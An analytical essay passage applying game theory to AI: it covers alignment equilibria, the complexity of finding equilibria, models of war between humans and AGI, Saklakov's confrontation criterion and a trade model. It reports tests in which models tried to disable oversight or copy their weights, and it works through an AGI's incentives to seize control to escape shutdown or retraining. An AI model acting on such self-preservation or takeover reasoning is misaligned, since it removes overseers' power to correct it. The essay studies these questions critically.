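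The definition's main weakness as an account of alignment is that it takes people's comparisons as given. If people prefer a flattering or confidently wrong response, the equilibrium will favour it too. The definition also doesn't protect minorities. Without the penalty, a response that 51% of people prefer to each alternative becomes the only response the policy gives. In practice, developers also use a learned model of people's preferences in place of the people themselves, so an equilibrium may exploit that model's errors. Cai and colleagues treat conflicts between groups as a separate problem that needs other methods, such as bargaining or explicit measures of social welfare.

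The reason to expect this equilibrium is also unusual, because it depends on a training algorithm rather than on independent agents reasoning about each other. A developer runs both sides of the game to train one model, which reaches the equilibrium if the algorithm converges to it. For some algorithms, mathematicians have proved convergence only for the average of all the policies produced during training. For others, they have proved it for the final policy, which a developer would normally release. Neither result implies anything about how the model will act with other agents after deployment, because that is a different game with different payoffs.

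### Finding and counting equilibria

A proof that an equilibrium exists may provide no practical way to find it. In finite two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium can be found efficiently by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the payoff table. The method may still be impractical if the table is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so developers of language models approach the equilibrium through training instead of writing out the table.

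Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when payoffs don't sum to a constant. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for a reason like the one behind the Lemke–Howson method. Each problem describes a huge set of points linked into paths, where each point leads to at most one next point and follows from at most one previous point. Given the start of one path, there must be another end somewhere, and the task is to find one. Each step is easy to compute, but the path may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

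Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players in 2006. With three or more players, the result concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. Even in small games, the exact probabilities may be irrational, so a computer cannot write them as fractions. In a simplified three-player poker game that Nash solved in 1951, one of the probabilities in the only equilibrium is (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

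The argument that highly capable agents will play an equilibrium because they are intelligent depends on their being able to find one. In the worst case, the computation required may grow exponentially with the size of the game, for any agent. But these results describe the hardest games of a given size. Small games such as those above can be solved in a few lines of algebra, and large games with special structure can also be easy to solve.

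Establishing uniqueness is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and logic problems that computer scientists have long tried to solve efficiently. Someone who finds a second equilibrium can prove it exists by presenting it, since anyone can check that no player gains by switching strategies. There is no known way to prove as briefly that a large game has no second equilibrium, unless the game has a feature that rules one out, such as strict dominance or Rosen's condition.

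## The claim that humans and AGI will attack each other

Salib and Goldstein's game has two players with two actions each, so a few comparisons are enough to check its equilibrium. The payoffs are harder to assess, and fairly modest changes to them can add a peaceful equilibrium or remove the one in which both sides attack.

### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AGI

The players are "humans" and "AIs", each acting as a single decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein borrow this simplification from models of war between states. They think it may suit an AGI quite well, because copies of one system that share goals and can coordinate would in effect act as one. It suits humans less well because, by their own account, the company that owns an AGI would decide whether to shut it down and would gain most of the benefit, while the rest of humanity would bear much of the risk of retaliation.

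The game concerns AGIs of moderate power. People can switch off a much weaker system at will, and a much stronger one could overpower humanity with little risk to itself. An AGI between these extremes might win or lose an all-out conflict.

Each player can attack the other or ignore it and pursue its own goals. A human attack includes shutting the AGI down, retraining it or keeping it under total control. An AGI attack includes anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume an attacker tries to disempower the other side permanently, since an opponent who survived could regroup and strike back.

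The argument that humans and AGI will attack each other rests largely on the law. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it, and courts and police would support that decision. A company will want to replace an AGI whose goals only partly match its own, because any computing power the AGI uses for other goals is a loss to the company. The AGI cannot achieve its goals if the company deletes it or changes those goals, so it has a reason to disempower anyone who could do so. Legal penalties would not deter it, because it already expects the worst that humans can do to it.

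Some experimental evidence supports the AGI's side of this argument. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models tried to disable their oversight or to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. These tests suggest that an AI system may try to avoid being replaced. But the equilibrium depends on how a system would rank a war with humans against a peace in which nobody tried to replace it, which the tests do not show.

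Salib and Goldstein choose these payoffs:

| | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, multiplied by 1,000. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for both sides, and mutual attack is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

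The exact numbers do not matter, as Salib and Goldstein point out, as long as their order stays the same. They give four assumptions in support of that order:

1. A successful attacker can use the resources that the other side would have consumed.
2. Attacks are costly, because they use up resources, cause collateral damage and expose the attacker to a counterattack.
3. Offence has the advantage over defence, so it is better to attack than to face an attack passively.
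4. Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

A game can satisfy all four and still not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players have 6000 between them in peacetime, and a one-sided attack destroys 3500 of it. The attacker takes the remaining 2500, and the victim gets 0. The attacker has still seized the victim's resources with some loss, fighting back is still better than doing nothing, and mutual attack is still more destructive, leaving only 2000 in total. But each player now prefers peace to attacking alone.

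A prisoner's dilemma therefore also requires the assumption that a one-sided attack destroys less than the victim's share of the resources, which is 3000 here. The attacker's payoff of 5000 implies that the attack destroys only 1000. Nothing in Salib and Goldstein's argument about law or training supports a figure that low, although it would be plausible if one side could win quickly and cleanly.

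Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could instead model the situation as an assurance game or as chicken, a game in which each player would rather yield than have both attack. They use the prisoner's dilemma because, they say, it is a widely used model of conflict without law and the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to test a proposed remedy on the prisoner's dilemma, but it is not evidence that humans and AGI will be in one.

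### How the equilibrium depends on the payoffs

With 2500 for a lone attacker and the other payoffs unchanged, the game is as follows:

| | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1000, 1000 | 2500, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 2500 | 3000, 3000 |

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player who stopped attacking would drop from 1000 to 0. Peace is now an equilibrium too, because a player who attacked alone would drop from 3000 to 2500. Suppose a player thinks the other side will attack with probability a. Ignoring then has an expected payoff of 3000(1 − a), and attacking has an expected payoff of 2500(1 − a) + 1000a. Ignoring is better when 500(1 − a) is greater than 1000a, that is, when a is below 1/3.

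If a lone attacker gets T, where T is below 3000, a player does better by attacking once the chance that the other will attack exceeds (3000 − T)/(4000 − T). This threshold is 2/3 when T is 1000, but only 1/11 when T is 2900. Peace is an equilibrium in both cases, but in the second it would survive only between players who trusted each other a great deal.

The possibility of retaliation could reduce a lone attacker's payoff to this range. Early in the Cold War, John von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Both superpowers later built weapons that could survive a first strike, which made attacking first much less attractive. Suppose the victim in Salib and Goldstein's original game has a 50% chance of retaliating and leaving the attacker with nothing. The attacker's expected payoff then falls from 5000 to 2500, and peace becomes an equilibrium, as it would with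 any chance of retaliation above 40%.

One argument for conflict holds that an AGI would destroy humanity as soon as it could, since humans are the main threat to its plans. This argument predicts war only if attack is the only equilibrium, which requires ruling out deterrence by threat of retaliation. Such deterrence might fail if humans had no weapon that could survive an AGI's first strike and then harm the AGI, but that claim about military capabilities needs its own evidence.

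Peace also requires that neither side gain from attacking alone. If a lone attack yields 2500 for the AGI but 5000 for humans, attacking is dominant for humans. The AGI expects this and does better by attacking too, so mutual attack is again the only equilibrium. This makes Salib and Goldstein's conclusion more robust than their symmetric table suggests, because the two sides' payoffs could easily differ. A company might lose very little by deleting a misaligned model, whereas nearly any AGI would need a lot of resources to overthrow humanity.

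Changing a different payoff produces Chicken. Suppose a war would be so destructive that each side gets −500 from mutual attack, and the other payoffs are as in the original table. A player who expects an attack now prefers to give in and get 0, so mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium. Peace is not an equilibrium either, because a lone attacker still gets 5000. In each of the two pure equilibria, one side attacks and the other gives in. In the mixed equilibrium, each side attacks with probability 0.8, so there is war 64% of the time and peace only 4% of the time. Chicken contradicts the assumption that fighting back is better than doing nothing. It would also be an odd model of a conflict in which the loser is destroyed, since it is hard to see what a player could lose by fighting that it would not lose by giving in.

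Salib and Goldstein run their own sensitivity test by considering a version of the game in which AI systems have basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans can exploit the AGI, making it work mostly for them, or ignore it, and the AGI can attack or obey.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AGI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

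The AGI's payoff is listed first. Exploiting is dominant for humans, and an AGI that expects exploitation gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking. The only equilibrium is therefore for humans to exploit and the AGI to obey. In effect, the rights give the AGI 1500 of the 5000 that humans would get by attacking alone, which is enough to keep it from rebelling. Oddly, humans would be less safe if they became kinder, because an AGI that expected humans to ignore it would attack.

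This solution is impossible if a lone attacker's payoff is 3999 instead of 5000. The AGI must receive more than 1000 to prefer obedience, and humans must keep more than 3000 to prefer exploiting the AGI to ignoring it. Both conditions can hold only if there is more than 4000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein conclude that negative rights are too fragile a safeguard. They also doubt that an AGI would believe humans' promise to respect such rights, since every improvement in its treatment would leave humans worse off.

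The same test applies to Salib and Goldstein's main claim. As a lone attacker's payoff falls from 5000, negative rights stop working at 4000, and below 3000 peace becomes an equilibrium without any rights. They discuss the change at 4000 but not the one at 3000.

### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to bring a suit. But the parties could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AGI designs a vaccine in return for computing power.

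Without enforcement, a sale is also a small prisoner's dilemma. Buyer and seller each get 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, that party gets 0 and the other gets 5. Salib and Goldstein suppose that if a court makes the party who cheated pay damages, each gets 2 instead. Performing is then dominant, since it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other party performs and 2 rather than 1 if not.

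A gain of 3 from a sale is no match for the 5000 that a lone attacker gets. However, sales can be repeated, whereas an attack ends the game. In the combined game, players can trade or attack in each round, and those who never attack add up their gains from trade. After 1,667 rounds each has 5001. Salib and Goldstein reduce the whole game to a single choice between attacking and trading:

| | Attack | Keep trading |
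|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Keep trading** | 0, 5000 | over 5000 each |

Salib and Goldstein note that contract rights turn the game into an assurance game, in which peace is an equilibrium but mutual attack remains one. They argue that the players would choose peace because two criteria for equilibrium selection, payoff dominance and risk dominance, favour it. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action.

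Trade becomes payoff-dominant once its total gains, V, exceed 5000, but it becomes risk-dominant only once V exceeds 6000. Trading is better than attacking when the chance that the other side attacks is below (V − 5000)/(V − 4000). This threshold is about 0.1% after 1,667 rounds, so even a slight suspicion would justify an attack. It rises to 50% after 2,000 rounds, when V is 6000, and to 96% when V is 30,000. The argument therefore depends on the gains from trade being much larger than the gains from conquest, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

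The paper's appendix proves a version with three rounds and smaller numbers. A player gets 12 if both trade peacefully throughout, 10 if only they attack, 2 if both attack, and 0 if only the other attacks. The appendix describes peaceful trade as the unique risk-dominant equilibrium, but with these payoffs it ties with mutual attack, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade expects 6 from either choice.

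The appendix also assumes that an attacker loses its earlier earnings. A player who trades for two rounds and then attacks gets 10 in total, which excludes the 8 it earned from trading. But an AGI that had spent years buying computing power would presumably still have it when it attacked. If attackers kept their earnings, attacking alone in the last round would yield a total of 18, while trading would yield 12, so both sides would attack in that round. Knowing this, neither would have a reason to wait, and the same reasoning applied to each earlier round would lead both to attack in the first. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem in the main text by assuming that the game has no fixed last round, a condition that matters for cooperation in repeated games generally.

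Trade must also be valuable to players who care less about the future than the present. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. That is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of 0.999, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3000, so no number of rounds could make trade worth 5000. For trade to be worth more than that, the discount factor has to exceed 0.9994. Players who traded every minute could easily meet this condition, but players who made one large deal a year probably could not.

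The trading game leaves out the 3000 that each side gets in the original game from being left in peace. If trading partners received it as well, they would need only 667 rounds to pass 5000. But the prize for a lone attacker also stays at 5000 however rich the two sides become. If trade made the victim wealthier, an attacker would have more to seize.

Salib and Goldstein draw their evidence that trade promotes peace from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could have permanently disempowered the other with one attack, so they are weak evidence about a game in which either side can.

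Salib and Goldstein also recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are powerful enough to attack. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be a credible sign that they meant to cooperate. In an assurance game, each side wants peace if it expects the other to keep it, so such a signal can lead both sides to choose peace when the payoffs alone don't ensure it. The signal has little value, however, if humans could easily withdraw the rights later, or if humans have nothing to sell that a much more capable AGI would want.

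### Uncertainty about the AGI's motives

*War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AGI might deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. If humans and an AGI could each destroy the other, they could end up in all-out war even if both would prefer peace. Attempts to control the AGI might then cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent.

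The keywords of that abstract include the prisoner's dilemma, but the full article, *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (Totschnig, 2025), uses an assurance game. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026), Totschnig concludes that humanity's best option is to surrender first if the probability that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

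The payoffs used earlier, which are not Totschnig's, can illustrate how such a threshold arises. Suppose humans get 2500 from attacking alone and so prefer peace. Only the AGI knows its motives. With probability h, it is cooperative and also gets 2500 from attacking alone. Otherwise, it is hostile, gets 5000 from attacking alone, and attacks regardless of what humans do.

If both sides choose at the same time, humans should attack whenever the chance of an AGI attack exceeds 1/3. When h is below 2/3, the possibility of a hostile AGI is enough to put the chance above 1/3. Humans therefore attack, and a cooperative AGI predicts this and attacks too. War is the only equilibrium, so it occurs even if the AGI is cooperative. When h is above 2/3, peace between humans and a cooperative AGI is also an equilibrium.

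Suppose that humans can move first, by visibly and permanently giving up their ability to attack. A cooperative AGI then has nothing to fear and prefers peace, which gives humans 3000. A hostile AGI attacks, which gives them 0. The expected payoff from surrender is therefore 3000h, compared with 1000 from war, so surrender is better for humans when h is above 1/3. If h is 1/2, for example, war is certain when both sides choose at the same time, but humans have an even chance of peace if they surrender first.

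The threshold depends on how an AGI would treat people who had surrendered. If a cooperative AGI that held all the power left humans with only 1200, surrender would be better than war only when h was above 5/6. Humans also have to estimate h without being able to test what the AGI would do once they were defenceless.

Mossakowski and Grass consider Totschnig's model too static because it leaves out options between attack and surrender and gives each player only one turn, so humans cannot show over time that they are willing to cooperate. They propose that humans and AGI build trust gradually and then make a lasting peace agreement. This could work in an assurance game, provided that humans who planned to attack would not behave in the same reassuring way. It would not help against an AGI for which attack is the dominant strategy, because that AGI would attack even if it were certain of humans'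 good intentions.

Mossakowski and Grass also suggest replacing Nash equilibrium with other solution concepts. In a Berge equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy that is best for the other. Peace is the only Berge equilibrium of Salib and Goldstein's original game, because each side always does better when the other ignores it than when the other attacks it. But this result does not explain why a self-interested AGI would act for humans' benefit. Mossakowski and Grass say that a Berge equilibrium requires each side to know the other's goals, to believe that the other is trying to advance its goals in return, and to be able to detect betrayal. They say current AI development meets none of these conditions.

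The other suggestion is correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a constitution both sides have negotiated, recommends an action to each player. In an assurance game, a recommendation of peace gives each side a reason to expect peace from the other, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has no effect because each player still does better by attacking.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* instead treats war as a failure of bargaining. War destroys resources, so there is usually some way of dividing them that both sides would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war must therefore show why the two sides fail to agree. Goldstein argues that two standard causes of such failure are especially likely between humans and AGI. One is poor information, since AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret. The other is the difficulty of making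 binding commitments.

A shift in power can create a commitment problem of this kind. If humans are stronger today but expect the AGI to be stronger in ten years, an agreement that suits both sides now may not suit the AGI later, and humans may prefer to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein describe this danger, but a game played once with fixed payoffs can't represent it.

### Saklakov's confrontation criterion

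The models so far simply assume a payoff for attacking. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives one from an AGI's patience and its risk of being shut down. The AGI receives a reward r in each period that it operates. Its discount factor is γ, and in each period humans shut it down with probability p, after which it receives nothing. If it never confronts them, it is still running after t periods with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so its expected total reward is

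V(cooperate) = r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The AGI can instead seize control at once. It then pays a single cost C, forgoes the current period's reward, and receives r in every later period with no risk of shutdown:

V(confront) = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

The AGI's incentive to confront humans is the difference, Δ = V(confront) − V(cooperate). If Δ is positive, the AGI gains by seizing control.

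In Saklakov's main example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, the risk of shutdown per period p is 0.01 and the reward per period r is 1. Cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25, and confrontation is worth 99 − C. The AGI gains from confrontation if C is below 48.75, so it would give up the equivalent of nearly 49 periods' reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown per period. A less patient AGI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, would gain only if C were below about 3.74.

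These figures are based on the assumption that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If failure meant being shut down immediately, an AGI in the main example would need about a 51% chance of success to gain from confrontation at no cost, and about a 71% chance at a cost of 20. The moderately powerful AGI that Salib and Goldstein have in mind might not be that confident of winning.

Saklakov then adds a human player, who can trust the AGI or preempt it by trying to shut it down. The AGI can cooperate or fight. The payoffs are mostly verbal, with the human's first:

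| | AGI cooperates | AGI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Human trusts** | high, high | very low, V(confront) |
| **Human preempts** | moderate, 0 | low, low |

The "high" payoff for a trusted AGI that cooperates is V(cooperate). Under Saklakov's "confrontation equilibrium criterion", if Δ is zero or positive, there is no stable peaceful equilibrium and conflict follows. If Δ is negative, a peaceful equilibrium can exist.

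The criterion correctly implies that trust and cooperation are not an equilibrium when Δ is positive, since a trusted AGI would gain by fighting. But the argument for what happens instead relies on Saklakov's mistaken claim that preempting is the human's dominant strategy when Δ is zero or positive. According to the table, a human facing a cooperative AGI gets a high payoff from trusting it and only a moderate one from preempting. Preempting is better only if the AGI is likely enough to fight.

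The criterion also fails when Δ is exactly zero. A trusted AGI then gets the same payoff from fighting as from cooperating, so cooperating is a best response to trust. Trusting is also the human's best response to cooperation, so trust and cooperation form a Nash equilibrium. Saklakov is right to see this equilibrium as precarious, because the AGI would lose nothing by fighting instead.

Whether mutual conflict is an equilibrium depends on a comparison that the table does not settle. An AGI that fights a preempting human gets a "low" payoff, and one that cooperates gets 0. If "low" means more than 0, perhaps because the AGI has some chance of winning, it should fight. If "low" means less than 0, it should accept being shut down. Saklakov's informal proof describes the AGI as being shut down either way, in which case fighting would only add the cost C, for a payoff of −C. The results for each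 possibility are as follows:

| | Fighting a preempting human beats being shut down | Being shut down beats fighting a preempting human |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ positive** | Mutual conflict is the only equilibrium | The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies |
| **Δ zero** | Trust with cooperation and mutual conflict are both equilibria | Trust with cooperation is an equilibrium, and mutual conflict is not |
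| **Δ negative** | Trust with cooperation and mutual conflict are both equilibria | Trust with cooperation is the only equilibrium |

Saklakov's prediction of certain conflict holds only when Δ is positive and the AGI does better by fighting than by being shut down. When Δ is positive but the AGI does better by being shut down, at least one player has a reason to switch from every combination of pure strategies, as in matching pennies. The AGI fights if the human trusts it, the human preempts if the AGI fights, the AGI cooperates if the human preempts, and the human trusts the AGI if it cooperates.

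In the main example with a cost of 10, a trusted AGI gets 50.25 from cooperating and 89 from fighting, while an AGI that fights a preempting human gets −10. If the human's payoffs are 4 for high, 2 for moderate, 1 for low and 0 for very low, then in the mixed equilibrium the AGI fights with probability 2/3 and the human preempts with probability about 0.79. Trust and cooperation occur together only about 7% of the time, so the outlook is still poor, but conflict is not certain.

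When Δ is negative, peace may be only one of two equilibria. An AGI that would rather cooperate with a trusting human may still fight one who is about to shut it down, and a human who expects it to fight will attack first. Saklakov introduces the game as having a dangerous equilibrium and a peaceful one, but then concludes that a negative Δ is the way to guarantee a stable peace. In an assurance game, a negative Δ ensures that peace is possible, but the players may still end up fighting.

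The conclusion is stronger for the kind of aligned AGI that Saklakov describes, whose values subtract a very large amount C from its payoff if it fights humans. If C also applies when it fights a human who preempts, the AGI prefers being shut down to fighting back, and cooperation is its dominant strategy. The only equilibrium is then for the human to trust and the AGI to cooperate, as long as the human knows the AGI's payoffs. A human who doubted those payoffs, like the humans in Totschnig's argument, might preempt an AGI that would never have fought.

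A deeper problem is that the two halves of the analysis treat shutdown differently. In the formulas, p is a fixed number that neither side controls. In the game, the human decides whether to shut the AGI down, and Saklakov acknowledges that the AGI's incentive could change if it expected an attack, but keeps Δ fixed anyway. If trusting the AGI means never shutting it down, p should be 0 when the human trusts it. Cooperation is then worth r/(1 − γ), and the AGI's incentive becomes

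Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ) = −C − r.

This is negative for any positive reward and any cost of zero or more, however patient the AGI is. An AGI that never faces shutdown gains nothing by seizing control, because it would incur the cost and lose a period's reward to remove a risk that does not exist. On this reading, trust and cooperation are always an equilibrium of Saklakov's game, even for a misaligned AGI. This follows from the model's definition of misalignment, under which the AGI wants only to keep running and has no use for the resources that humans control. In Salib and Goldstein's game, by contrast, a lone attacker profits by taking those resources.

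Humans who trust an AGI today could change their minds later, and a positive p can represent that risk. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 10, the AGI gains from confrontation once the chance of shutdown exceeds about 0.12% per period. Whether peace is an equilibrium would then depend on whether humans could and would commit to keeping the chance below that level. They might not want to, because shutting down an AGI is also how they would correct one that had gone wrong.

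## The claim that superintelligent agents may be useless to weaker ones

Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade would bring peace assumes that humans and AGIs each want what the other sells. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, from March 2026, proves that under certain conditions the two groups would not trade at all, however good the AI's products were. The powerful agents would be "useless" in the narrow sense that they add nothing to the weaker agents' payoffs in equilibrium, because the weaker agents never buy from them.

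### How money circulates in the model

Each agent is both a producer and a consumer. The total amount of money is fixed, and we can set it at 1. Each agent chooses what share of its money to spend on each agent, itself included, and keeps to those shares in every period. The shares form a spending matrix P, in which Pᵢⱼ is the share of agent j's money that goes to agent i, so each column adds up to 1. If the list xₜ gives the money each agent holds in period t, then

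xₜ₊₁ = P xₜ.

*To AI or not to AI, to Buy Local or not* (Cai, Xu and Xu, 2023) introduced this matrix to study when buying from local producers is in a buyer's own interest.

As long as money can pass from any agent to any other, directly or through others, the agents' average holdings settle at a stationary distribution x, which satisfies Px = x. Each agent then receives as much as it spends. An agent's payoff is its long-run utility per period, which is its holdings in x multiplied by the utility it gets per dollar.

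An agent therefore cares about both how much a dollar buys and how many dollars come back. In one of the paper's examples, Agent 1 can get 9.8 units of utility per dollar from Agent 2 or 1 unit per dollar from Agent 3. Agent 2 spends 1% of its money on Agent 1, while Agent 3 spends half. Agent 1 does slightly better by buying only from Agent 3. It then ends up with 27.4% of all the money and a payoff of about 0.274, compared with 2.8% and about 0.271 if it buys only from Agent 2.

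### Best responses with two agents

Suppose agent A spends a share p of its money on agent B, and B spends a share q of its money on A. A dollar gives A utility a if A spends it on itself and b if A spends it on B. A dollar gives B utility c if B spends it on A and d if B spends it on itself. In the stationary distribution, the money A pays to B equals the money B pays to A, so A holds q/(p + q) of the total and B holds p/(p + q). A's payoff is

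V_A = q[a + p(b − a)] / (p + q).

The rate at which this changes as A raises p is

q[(b − a)q − a] / (p + q)².

The sign of this expression does not depend on p, so A's best response is usually all or nothing. If b is greater than a, A should spend everything on B when q is above a/(b − a) and nothing when q is below it. At exactly a/(b − a), any p is a best response. B's best response has the same form, with a threshold for p of d/(c − d).

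Since q cannot exceed 1, A will buy only if a/(b − a) is at most 1, so b must be at least 2a. Likewise, c must be at least 2d. Trade therefore happens only if each agent at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other. When both spend everything on each other, each holds half the money on average, so A gets b/2. If A stopped buying while B continued, A would end up with all the money and get a. A therefore has reason to keep buying only if b/2 is at least a.

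When each agent's products are better for the other than the other's own, but less than twice as good, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent gets 1 per dollar spent on its own products and 1.5 per dollar spent on the other's, and each starts with half the money. Full trade gives each a payoff of 0.75, and no trade gives each 0.5. If only one agent stops buying from the other, it gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. No trade is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would do better by trading.

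### An example with three equilibria

Now let a = 1, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 1, with the money again split equally at the start. A buys if q is at least 1/2, and B buys if p is at least 1/3. There are three equilibria:

| (p, q) | A's share of the money | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1/3, 1/2) | 3/5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the middle equilibrium, for instance, A gets 1 + (1/3) × 2 = 5/3 per dollar and holds 3/5 of the money, for a payoff of 1. There are no other equilibria. If A spends everything on B, B's best response is to spend everything on A. If A spends only part of its money on B, q must be 1/2, and B will choose that only if p is 1/3. If A buys nothing, B's best response is also to buy nothing.

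Full trade is the best of the three for both agents, and no other combination of shares would give either of them more. For a given q, A can get at most the larger of 1 and 3q/(1 + q), which peaks at 1.5 when q is 1. For a given p, B can get at most the larger of 1 and 4p/(1 + p), which never exceeds 2.

If each agent could only spend everything on the other or nothing, the payoffs would be as follows, with A's first:

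| | B buys from A | B buys nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys from B** | 1.5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A buys nothing** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is an assurance game, so the model has the usual problem of equilibrium selection.

For two agents, the paper gives a complete list of equilibria, which is rare among claims about AI. When all four utilities are positive, the list is:

| Condition | Equilibria (p, q) |
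|---|---|
| b < 2a or c < 2d | (0, 0) only |
| b > 2a and c > 2d | (0, 0), (d/(c − d), a/(b − a)) and (1, 1) |
| b = 2a and c > 2d | (0, 0), and q = 1 with any p from d/(c − d) to 1 |
| b > 2a and c = 2d | (0, 0), and p = 1 with any q from a/(b − a) to 1 |
| b = 2a and c = 2d | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

### Why no trade is always an equilibrium

Suppose B buys nothing from A. If A spends even 1% of its money on B in each period, it never gets that money back. A has lost half its money after 69 periods and has almost nothing left in the long run, so its payoff is 0. By buying nothing, A would keep its half of the total money and get a/2. The same is true for B, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium however much the agents value each other's products.

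Payoffs jump when both shares are 0. In the example, when q is 0, A's payoff is 0.5 if p is also 0, but 0 if p is even slightly positive. If both shares shrink towards zero while q stays three times as large as p, A always holds 3/4 of the money and its payoff approaches 0.75. Existence theorems that require continuous payoffs therefore do not apply, so the paper proves each equilibrium exists by checking directly that no agent can gain by switching.

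Other trading games have similar equilibria. *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who values an item at 2 and a seller whose cost is 0. If the buyer bids −1 and the seller asks 3, they do not trade. Neither can gain by changing only their own offer, because trading would mean accepting the other's price and losing 1. But the paper also studies a negotiation rule under which anyone who rejects an offer must reply with a price only slightly better for themselves. A buyer who faced an asking price of 3 would have to bid just under 3, which the seller would accept. In the spending model, prices are fixed, so the agents cannot leave the equilibrium this way.

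### The theorem behind the title

The theorem concerns two "more powerful" AI agents and two "less capable" humans. It assumes that every buyer gets more utility per dollar from either AI than from either human. Agents can also spend money on themselves, so an AI gets more per dollar from itself than from a human, and a human gets more from an AI than from itself or the other human. The theorem concludes that no money passes between the two groups in any equilibrium.

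The first step of the proof is that no AI buys from a human in equilibrium. An AI that did could spend the money on itself instead, getting more utility per dollar and having at least as much money in the long run. A human who bought from an AI would therefore never get the money back and would eventually have none, so that human would do better to keep the money among humans. This last step requires that humans be of some use to themselves or each other, an assumption missing from the theorem's statement. If they were of no use, a human would get 0 utility either way and might as well buy from an AI.

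Within each group, the two-agent analysis applies. If every agent would more than double its utility per dollar by buying from its partner, each pair has three equilibria and the whole game has nine. None of the nine includes trade between humans and AIs, so the theorem holds without an argument for choosing among them. In this respect the theorem is stronger than the two-agent example, in which trade and no trade are both possible.

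### What the result depends on

Whether AIs get more per dollar from themselves than from humans depends on prices as well as usefulness. Suppose an AI gets 10 per dollar from itself and 2 from a human, while the human gets 100 per dollar from the AI and 1 from itself. If these are the only two agents, they do not trade. If the human charged one-twelfth as much, the AI would get 24 per dollar from the human, which is more than double the 10 it gets from itself, and full trade would become an equilibrium. The AI's payoff would rise from 5 to 12 and the human's from 0.5 to 50. Production costs nothing in the model, so the human would gain by cutting its price, but the model does not allow price cuts.

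Another economic model is the trading post of Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, in which buyers put money on each good and divide the supply in proportion to what they put in. Prices in this game arise from the players' own behaviour, as *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019) explains. If nobody put money on human work, an AI could buy the entire supply for a fraction of a cent, so it would buy if it had any use for the work.

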